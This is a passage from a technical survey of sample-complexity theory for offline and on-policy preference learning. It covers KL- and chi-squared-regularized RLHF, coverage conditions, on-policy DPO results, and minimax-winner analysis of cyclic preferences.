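Earlier work did not obtain the fast rate. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* uses pessimism and needs only single-policy coverage, but the number of comparisons it requires grows like 1/ε², where ε is the target regret. The usual pessimistic proof compares π̂ with π_β under the fitted reward. The KL terms cancel, leaving the average reward error under π_β, which isn't squared.

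Zhao, Ye and colleagues kept the curvature and obtained a sample complexity of order 1/ε, but they needed all-policy coverage because the policy π_γ in their bound depends on the learner's errors, and nobody knows in advance which responses it will make more likely. They measure coverage by D², the largest squared error that a reward function can have on any response, relative to its mean squared error under πref.

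Their own algorithm avoids multiplying 1/ε by D², but it isn't offline. It collects about D²/β² labelled samples from πref, trains a policy on them, and then collects about 1/(βε) more from that policy. If it used only samples from πref, it would need on the order of D²/(βε).

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, were the first to reach order 1/ε with single-policy coverage. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, has three steps:

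1. Fit a reward function ḡ to the observed rewards by least squares.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(x, a) from each response's fitted reward to get ĝ. The penalty is a confidence radius of order √(log N/n) times D(x, a), the square root of the error ratio for that response.
3. Output the policy proportional to πref e^(ĝ/β).

With one prompt and no restriction on rewards, D²(a) is one divided by the response's reference probability, so rare responses lose the most.

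The main step of the proof replaces π_γ with π_β. Let Δ = ĝ − r*. With high probability Γ is at least as large as the error in ḡ, so Δ lies between −2Γ and 0 for every response. Let G(γ) be the average of Δ² under the best penalized policy for the reward r* + γΔ. Then

G′(γ) = (1/β) × (covariance of Δ² and Δ).

Since Δ is never positive, Δ² falls as Δ rises, and the covariance can't be positive. G is therefore largest at γ = 0, where the policy is π_β. Lowering the rewards moves probability away from the responses the learner undervalues most, which reduces the average squared error. If the learner overvalued some responses, their probability would increase and the argument would fail.

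The penalized regret is then at most the average of Δ² under π_β, divided by β. The number of samples needed is of order

D²(π_β) log N/(βε),

where D²(π_β) is the average of D²(x, a) over responses from π_β.

How far the single-policy coefficient falls below the all-policy coefficient depends on whether the rare response is good. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so D²(a) becomes 1/πref(a) − 1, and the all-policy coefficient in the three-response example is 99. At β = 0.1 the single-policy coefficient is 79, because π_β usually gives C, the rare response. If the reward of C were −1, π_β would almost always give B and the single-policy coefficient would be 1.6.

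### Lower bounds and the effect of a weak penalty

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, every algorithm needs at least order

C min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) log N

samples, where C is the largest density ratio of π_β. This nearly matches their upper bound, but C and D²(π_β) are different measures. In one of their examples with d features, D²(π_β) is about d times C. In another, the features of a rare response are the sum of the features of two common ones, so D²(π_β) is at most 12 however large C becomes.

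The gap closes when the learner considers every possible reward for a finite number K of prompt–response pairs. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, show that a version of KL-PCB is then optimal up to logarithmic factors, with penalized regret of order

min(KC/(βn), √(KC/n)).

With K = 100, C = 3 and n = 30,000, and ignoring constants, this is 0.05 for β = 0.2 and 0.1 for β = 0.1. Lowering β further leaves it at 0.1, because the penalty is then too weak to improve on the slow rate.

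K matters because π_β spreads its probability across responses. When the penalty is strong, the learner must estimate nearly every response's reward accurately. Even when the penalty is weak, π_β divides its probability among equally good responses, whereas an unpenalized learner could choose any one of them.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern when the KL divergence runs from πref to π. The fast rate holds with single-policy coverage, and the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

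### From observed rewards to comparisons

The algorithms above mostly learn from noisy numerical rewards. Zhao, Ji and colleagues extend KL-PCB to Bradley–Terry comparisons by replacing least squares with maximum likelihood. The extended algorithm still needs on the order of D²(π_β)/(βε) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for comparisons has the same dependence on β and ε when ε is small, but with C in place of D²(π_β).

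The extension assumes that πref produced both responses in every pair and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and B, Zhao, Ye and colleagues get an additional factor of e^B, similar to κ in the earlier bounds.

The definition of D² for comparisons also needs a correction. It lets the learner shift rewards by a constant before measuring the error, but as written the constant can differ between responses to the same prompt, which would make D² zero. The proof uses one constant for each prompt, as do the figures of 99, 79 and 1.6 above.

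*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that a number of comparisons of order 1/ε is enough, without pessimism. For every candidate reward, the best penalized policy stays within the ceiling on density ratios, so π_γ does too. Ji and colleagues note that this introduces a factor of e^(1/β) when the rewards have a range of 1. The factor is less than 3 at β = 1, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

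Liu shows that a greedy learner can fail badly when β is small, even if the data cover π_β well. In Liu's example, πref chooses a common action half the time and otherwise picks uniformly among thousands of rare ones. The common action succeeds three times in four, and each rare action succeeds half the time. The number of rare actions grows with the dataset, so each appears about once. Many rare actions succeed in their only trial, and the greedy learner treats them as certain to succeed. It gives them at least half of its probability, although π_β almost never chooses them, and its expected penalized regret is at least 9% of the largest possible value. On the same problems, the regret of Liu's pessimistic algorithm falls to zero as the dataset grows.

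For data with observed rewards, the example confirms Song and colleagues' conjecture that a KL penalty alone isn't enough under single-policy coverage.

### Converting back to ordinary regret

A developer usually cares about true reward, without the penalty. For any comparator π,

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J_β(π) − J_β(π̂)] + β KL(π‖πref) − β KL(π̂‖πref).

The bracket is at most the penalized regret, because π_β has the highest penalized value. The last term only lowers the total, so

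J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ penalized regret + β KL(π‖πref).

The extra term is zero for π = πref, so the learned policy is worse than the reference policy by at most its penalized regret. It can also surpass πref. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the penalized value of π_β is 0.65 and the value of πref is 0.405, so any learner with a penalized regret below 0.247 beats πref in true reward.

For other comparators, the extra term doesn't shrink with more data. Against always-C at β = 0.1, the term is 0.46, while the actual shortfall of π_β is 0.10, which unlimited data won't reduce either.

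To guarantee an ordinary regret of ε, the developer has to lower β along with ε. Setting β = ε/(2 KL(π‖πref)) makes the extra term ε/2, and the penalized regret must then be at most ε/2 too. Substituting into the bound for KL-PCB gives a sample size of order

D²(π_β) KL(π‖πref) log N/ε².

The required sample size therefore scales as 1/ε² again. Equivalently, with the best β for a given n, the ordinary regret is of order 1/√n, provided D²(π_β) stays bounded as β falls.

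The conversion can also give a bound that depends on the coverage of a policy other than the comparator. Suppose the developer only wants to match always-B. The fast bound still contains the coverage coefficient of π_β, which is 79 at β = 0.1, although the coefficient of always-B is only 1.6. The bounds for FREEHAND and χPO depend on the coverage of always-B instead.

The slow rate is a worst case. When one response is clearly best, π_β approaches always choosing it exponentially fast as β falls. At β = 0.05, the shortfall of π_β against always-C is about 0.0009, while the bound from the conversion is 0.23. If the best response leads every other response by a fixed amount, β has to fall only like 1/log(1/ε), and the number of samples grows almost like 1/ε. A developer would have to know something about the size of the lead to choose β this way.

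### A penalty that removes coverage from the fast rate

KL belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio under πref. KL uses f(z) = z log z, and the chi-squared penalty uses f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, whose second derivative is constant. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that if the second derivative of f is at least some positive constant everywhere, order log N/(βε) samples are enough, without pessimism or any coverage condition. The result also holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

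This works because an error in a response's reward changes that response's probability by at most about πref(a)/β times the error, so one misleading label can't make a rare response much more probable. The penalized regret is therefore at most of order 1/β times the mean squared error under πref, which can be controlled directly with the data.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, Zhao, Ji and colleagues compared a uniform reference policy with one that put an extra half of its probability on the digit 0. With a KL penalty, the two reference policies led to clearly different regret until the sample was large, but with a chi-squared penalty the difference disappeared at moderate sample sizes.

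Coverage returns in the conversion. The extra term is now β(C(π) − 1)/2, where C(π) is the average density ratio from the analysis of χPO. If the mean squared error of the reward differences is σ², ordinary regret against π is at most of order

σ²/β + β C(π).

Choosing β = σ/√C(π) makes this σ√C(π), which is of order √(C(π)/n), the same dependence on coverage and n as in χPO's bound. The fast rate did not depend on coverage because the penalized comparator stays close to the data. Coverage matters only when we measure regret against a policy far from the data.

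### Tasks with several random steps

When transitions are deterministic and each of H steps earns between 0 and 1, the density ratio of π_β over whole trajectories is at most e^(H/β). Liu shows that this ceiling disappears when transitions are random or the task ends at a random time. Some coverage remains, however. If a trajectory of π_β has some property with probability p, a trajectory of πref has it with probability at least

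e^(−2.75H/β) p^(1 + 6H/β),

where H is the effective number of steps. With β = 6H, πref produces anything that π_β does 1% of the time with probability at least 0.006%.

If K is the number of state–action pairs and C is the step coefficient of π_β, Liu's pessimistic algorithm needs order

K C H³/(βε)

samples for β ≥ 1.4H, up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound. Liu credits the earlier pessimistic algorithm of Hao and colleagues with a bound that grows like H⁷ in a related setting. But with β that large, π_β gives each action at most about twice its reference probability. Liu also acknowledges that, at the sample sizes in the simulations, the bounds exceed the regret of simply returning πref. These results assume a reward after every step, so they don't directly apply to comparisons of trajectories.

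### Fresh comparisons from an improving policy

A learner can improve its data by requesting new labels, which an offline learner cannot do. In January 2026, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compared offline learning with on-policy DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy, has a judge label them, and updates the policy with the DPO loss. The theory covers policies proportional to πref e^(θ · φ(x, a)), where φ(x, a) is a vector of d known features and θ has Euclidean norm at most R.

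The lower bound applies to every learner that sees only n labelled pairs from πref. On some problem, its expected KL(π_β‖π̂) is at least of order

min(C/n, 1/d²).

Here C measures how poorly a policy within distance R of π_β can cover the feature directions that π_β uses. It can be as large as about e^R. The theorem doesn't directly bound penalized regret, which uses the divergence with its arguments swapped, although the two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are close.

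Poor coverage hurts on-policy DPO mainly at the start. If the current weights are within r of the true ones, the next round's squared error is proportional to C(r)/n, where C(r) is the same coefficient for policies within distance r. A smaller error improves coverage, which reduces the next error. In the three-response example, only 2% of pairs from πref compare C with another response, but 32% of pairs do when they come from a policy that gives C 20% of the time.

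Let ε now be the error in θ. The paper assumes that β is about 1/R, and finds that offline DPO needs at least order C/ε² pairs, while on-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). With R = 10 and C = 22,000, and without constants, the totals are:

| Error in θ | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

The paper emphasizes that on-policy DPO converges exponentially in the number of rounds, but each round needs a batch large enough for the target accuracy. For small ε, the total number of pairs grows like 1/ε² for both methods. Since penalized regret is roughly proportional to ε², both have the fast rate in n. On-policy DPO needs fewer pairs because it replaces the factor C with R². Its first batch must still contain about C pairs, because it makes no useful progress until πref produces some good responses.

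A modified sampler removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. It draws half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to cover all feature directions evenly. The developer can compute this distribution and collect that half of the data before training, but the computation requires features for every prompt and response, which is impractical for open-ended text.

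### Experiments with on-policy labels

The paper tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR summaries with a small Pythia model, using a larger reward model as the judge. On-policy DPO's win rate and reward score rose substantially over five rounds. Offline DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's data, levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

A chat experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took its labels from another reward model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, adjusted for response length.

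| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8 |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2 |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4 |

On-policy DPO used labels for new responses in every round, so by the end it had used three times as many labels as offline DPO in the chat experiment and five times as many in the summary experiment. The results therefore don't separate the effect of better coverage from the effect of more data. Training offline DPO on the same number of labels, with all responses sampled from the starting model, would separate them.

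Repeated training can also change the comparator. REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward scores, penalizes departure from the previous round's policy instead of πref. If every update is exact, K rounds with penalty strength β produce the policy that is optimal for a penalty of strength β/K. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts part of the reward learned in earlier rounds kept improving and reached 44.1%. A weaker penalty would bring the policy closer to the optimum if training used the true reward, but the reward scores in this experiment came from a reward model, whose errors matter more as the penalty weakens.

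## Preferences that no reward function explains

The guarantees so far assume that a reward function explains the judges' preferences. Suppose that response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the winner's reward in each comparison must be higher than the loser's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. These three differences add up to about 2.54, so A's reward would have to exceed itself by that amount. No reward function fits these preferences, so J(π) is undefined, and so is regret defined as a difference in J.

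A learner can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward to such data, but the fitted ranking depends on which pairs the data contain. If the data compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the fitted reward for A is 1.69 higher than for C. The model then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although A actually wins 30%. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the fit ranks B first.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this forced transitivity as a decisive disadvantage of reward-based models, because real preferences can form cycles. Cycles don't even require inconsistent judges. If a third of judges rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. (A symmetric cycle at 0.7 is slightly too strong to arise this way, since any consistent ranking agrees with at most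 two of the three results.)

### The minimax winner

Without a reward, we can still compare policies directly. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to one from π′. Theorists then judge a policy by how it does against its strongest opponent, and the target is the minimax winner,

π_MW = the policy π that maximizes the smallest value of P(π beats π′) over all π′.

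Any policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above one half against every opponent. When the policy class includes all mixtures of responses, the minimax winner reaches this limit, so no policy beats it more than half the time.

The replacement for regret is the duality gap. Huang and colleagues define it with the score ℓ(a, b) = 2P(a beats b) − 1, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The gap is the best score any opponent achieves against π minus the worst score π achieves against any opponent. One policy's win is the other's loss, so the two parts are equal in size and

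gap(π) = 4 × (strongest opponent's win rate − 1/2).

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes the duality gap as a policy's regret under the preference model. The comparator is the learned policy's strongest opponent, so it changes with that policy, unlike the fixed comparators in earlier sections. The gap is never negative, so a policy can match the minimax winner on this measure but not surpass it.

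Here are the gaps for the cycle, with the behaviour distribution again giving A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01:

| Policy | Strongest opponent | Opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always C | 70% | 0.80 |
| A or B, equally often | Always A | 60% | 0.40 |
| Behaviour distribution | Always A | 57.6% | 0.30 |
| A, B or C, equally often | None above 50% | 50% | 0 |

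The minimax winner gives each of the three responses a third of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the minimax winner gives the response with the highest reward, so it agrees with the old target.

Cycles also make it less clear what it means to surpass the data. Always-A beats the behaviour distribution 57.6% of the time, but its duality gap is more than twice as large. The minimax winner only ties with the behaviour distribution. A developer who replaces a system whenever the new one wins a head-to-head test could therefore move further from the minimax winner.

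### Why the data must cover the opponents

When a reward function explains the preferences, a pessimistic learner only needs data that cover the comparator policy. Without one, data that cover only the minimax winner are not enough, because the learner must also estimate how that policy performs against every other policy.

Cui and Du (2022) proved this in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* for games in which one player maximizes a payoff and the other minimizes it. In their example, the first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and the data contain every pair of actions except (a₂, b₁).

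| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1 the solution is (a₁, b₁), because neither player gains by switching alone. In game 2 it is (a₂, b₂). The data contain both solutions but don't show which game the players are in. Even with unlimited samples, any strategies the learner chooses have a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games.

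The missing pair is one in which one player departs from the solution and the other doesn't. Cui and Du therefore require unilateral coverage, meaning that the data must cover each player's solution strategy paired with every possible strategy of the other. They prove that no weaker condition is enough in general, but note that a condition neither weaker nor stronger might also work.

Under unilateral coverage, their algorithm computes a cautious payoff estimate for each player, low for the maximizing player and high for the minimizing player. In a one-step game with K actions per player, the duality gap is at most of order K√(C_uni/n), ignoring logarithms, where C_uni is the largest density ratio over the required pairs of strategies. The proof bounds the first player's shortfall by the uncertainty in the payoffs when that player's true solution faces the opponent strategy that is worst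 for it under the cautious estimates. Errors in the data determine which strategy that is, so the data must cover all of the opponent's strategies. Pessimism doesn't remove this requirement, because a learner can avoid poorly covered responses itself but can't prevent an opponent from using them.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a feature-based version of the same condition when several agents learn from human feedback.

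For preferences, unilateral coverage can require far fewer pairs than full coverage. If there are 1,000 responses and the minimax winner always gives the same one, unilateral coverage requires only the 999 pairs that contain it, out of 499,500. But this reduction requires a developer to choose pairs with the right response in mind. When both responses are drawn independently from πref, covering every opponent requires πref to produce every response any opponent might give, which is all-policy coverage.

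In the cycle, the minimax winner's density ratio is 33, because it chooses C a third of the time while C makes up only 1% of the responses in the data. The unilateral coefficient is 3,333, which comes from pairing C with itself, a tie by definition. For pairs of different responses, the largest ratio is 85, which is still above 33.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that unilateral coverage is circular, because checking it requires knowing the solution that the learner is trying to find. This is a fair objection to using the condition to test a dataset, but one can still run Cui and Du's algorithm, which doesn't take the coverage coefficient as an input.

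### An impossibility result for preferences

Cui and Du's game isn't a preference game, because its two players have different roles and payoffs. In a preference game, swapping the two responses must reverse the score. Huang and colleagues show that this symmetry, which might have made learning easier, doesn't help enough.

Their example has one prompt and four responses. In its simplest form, πref gives a and b half the time each and never gives c or d. Every comparison is a coin flip unless d meets a different response:

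| Response facing d | Preference model 1 | Preference model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Ties | Always loses |
| b | Always loses | Ties |
| c | Always wins | Always loses |

Always-a is a minimax winner in model 1 and always-b is one in model 2, and each has a density ratio of only 2. But the data contain only comparisons between a and b, which tie in both models, so each label is a fair coin flip under either model. A learner therefore can't determine from the data which model is correct, even when these two are the only candidates.

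By the theorem, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the models for every n, but the example gives a stronger bound. If the learned policy gives the responses with probabilities p_a, p_b, p_c and p_d, its gap is 2 max(0, p_b − p_c, p_d) in model 1 and 2(p_a + p_c) in model 2. The two gaps always add up to at least 1, so the expected gap is at least 1/2 in one of the models. In that model, the strongest opponent wins at least 62.5% of the time on average.

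### Competing with covered opponents

The opponent in the example wins by using a response that the data never contain. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm, an iterative version of χPO, whose guarantee separates opponents like this from the ones the data cover. It works as follows:

1. Fit a preference model ℓ̂ to the n labelled comparisons by least squares.
2. Sample m further pairs of responses from πref, which need no labels.
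3. In each of T rounds, draw a response to each prompt from the current policy and treat it as the opponent. The reward of any other response is its estimated score against that opponent.
4. Update the policy by regression on the difference in this reward between the two responses in each unlabelled pair. The update includes χPO's penalty for departing from πref and another for departing from the previous policy.
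5. Return one of the T policies at random.

The policy thus learns by playing against itself, with ℓ̂ as the judge.

Let Π_C be the set of policies whose chi-squared divergence from πref is at most C for every prompt. With high probability, the duality gap is at most of order

min over C ≥ 1 of [s(C) + C (V_max/√m + 1/√n)],

leaving out logarithms of the class sizes and of the failure probability. V_max limits the size of the implicit reward gaps. The term s(C) is how much better the strongest opponent overall does against the learned policy than the strongest opponent in Π_C. It is small if some well-covered opponent exploits the policy's weaknesses nearly as well as any other. A rare response that beats the policy therefore does no harm to the bound if a common response beats it equally often.

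In the four-response example, s(C) can't be small in both models. If the learned policy is always-a and model 2 is correct, d beats a every time while every covered opponent only ties with a, so s(C) is 1 for every C.

The proof also gives a guarantee that doesn't contain s(C). No opponent in Π_C can have an expected score against the learned policy above order C(V_max/√m + 1/√n), and one run achieves this for every C at once. This is the closest counterpart to the earlier guarantees against every covered comparator. Since πref has zero divergence from itself, it beats the learned policy at most slightly more than half the time, provided the policy class contains it. This guarantee may be more useful to a developer than a small duality gap, because the opponent is only hypothetical, and one built from responses nobody has seen may not be worth worrying about.

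If every policy in the class has a divergence of at most C, then s(C) is zero and the gap is of order C/√n once m is large. Huang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for a gap of ε grows like C/ε², but their bound gives C²/ε². The algorithm also needs strong realizability assumptions, since the policy class must contain the exact solution of every update that could occur.

### Adding a penalty to the game

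Most other offline results for general preferences aim for the equilibrium of a modified game, in which each player's score includes a KL penalty of strength β for departing from πref. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) report in *Beyond Pessimism* that a pessimistic method by Ye and colleagues (2024) finds this equilibrium with an error of order 1/√n under unilateral coverage.

Zhang and colleagues reach a rate of 1/n without pessimism. They fit the scores by least squares and compute the equilibrium of the fitted game. The penalized duality gap is then at most of order

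(1/β + 1/β³) C_uni log N/n,

where N is the number of candidate score functions. C_uni here is a unilateral coefficient based on squared estimation errors instead of density ratios.

The proof first bounds the distance between the learned policies and the true equilibrium by 2/β times an estimation error. This error is the largest mistake in any response's estimated score against the true equilibrium policy, so it involves only unilateral departures. The remaining error cancels because one player's gain is the other's loss. As with penalized regret, the gap grows with the square of the distance between the policies, which gives the 1/n rate. An exact equilibrium may take a lot of computation to find, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse T rounds of self-play, which add an error of order 1/(β√T).

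The penalty can make the target itself poor when preferences form a cycle. The table gives the penalized equilibrium for the cycle, with πref equal to the behaviour distribution:

| β | Probabilities of A, B and C | Win rate against πref | Strongest opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60%, 39%, 1% | 50% | 57.6% |
| 1 | 69%, 30%, 1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| 0.2 | 84%, 10%, 6% | 55.4% | 64.8% |
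| 0.1 | 70%, 10%, 20% | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| 0.01 | 36%, 30%, 34% | 50.6% | 51.3% |

Every equilibrium beats πref, but those at β = 0.2 and 0.1 are easier to exploit than πref. A moderate penalty lets the policy shift towards A, which does well against the common response B, but it keeps C too rare to protect against an opponent that always gives C. A learner with zero penalized gap at β = 0.2 would still lose to that opponent nearly two-thirds of the time.

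Reducing β fixes this, but the factor 1/β³ then grows quickly. With the constants in the proof, the coefficient of the squared estimation error is 12 at β = 1 and about 10 million at β = 0.01. As with ordinary regret, removing the penalty adds β KL(π′‖πref) to the bound for an opponent π′, so β must shrink in proportion to the target gap ε. The bound then requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ comparisons, so the fast rate becomes slower than the 1/ε² rate of iterative χPO when all opponents are covered.

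*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also proves its 1/ε result for penalized general preferences. The proof requires only what the paper calls single-policy coverage, which here means coverage of πref. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because opponents in the penalized game can give only responses that πref can give, which rules out an opponent that gives d when πref never does. If πref gives d with a small probability, the equilibrium can make d at most e^(1/β) times as likely, the same limit as with rewards between 0 and 1.

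Chen and Zhang extend the penalized approach to games with any number of players who each receive numerical rewards. To avoid the circularity, they require the data to cover each player's departures while the others follow their reference policies, which the developer knows. Their bound also shrinks at a rate of 1/n, but it contains a factor of e^(m/β) for m players. With two players and β = 0.1, that factor is about 485 million, so a developer could confirm that the data meet the coverage condition and still get no useful guarantee.
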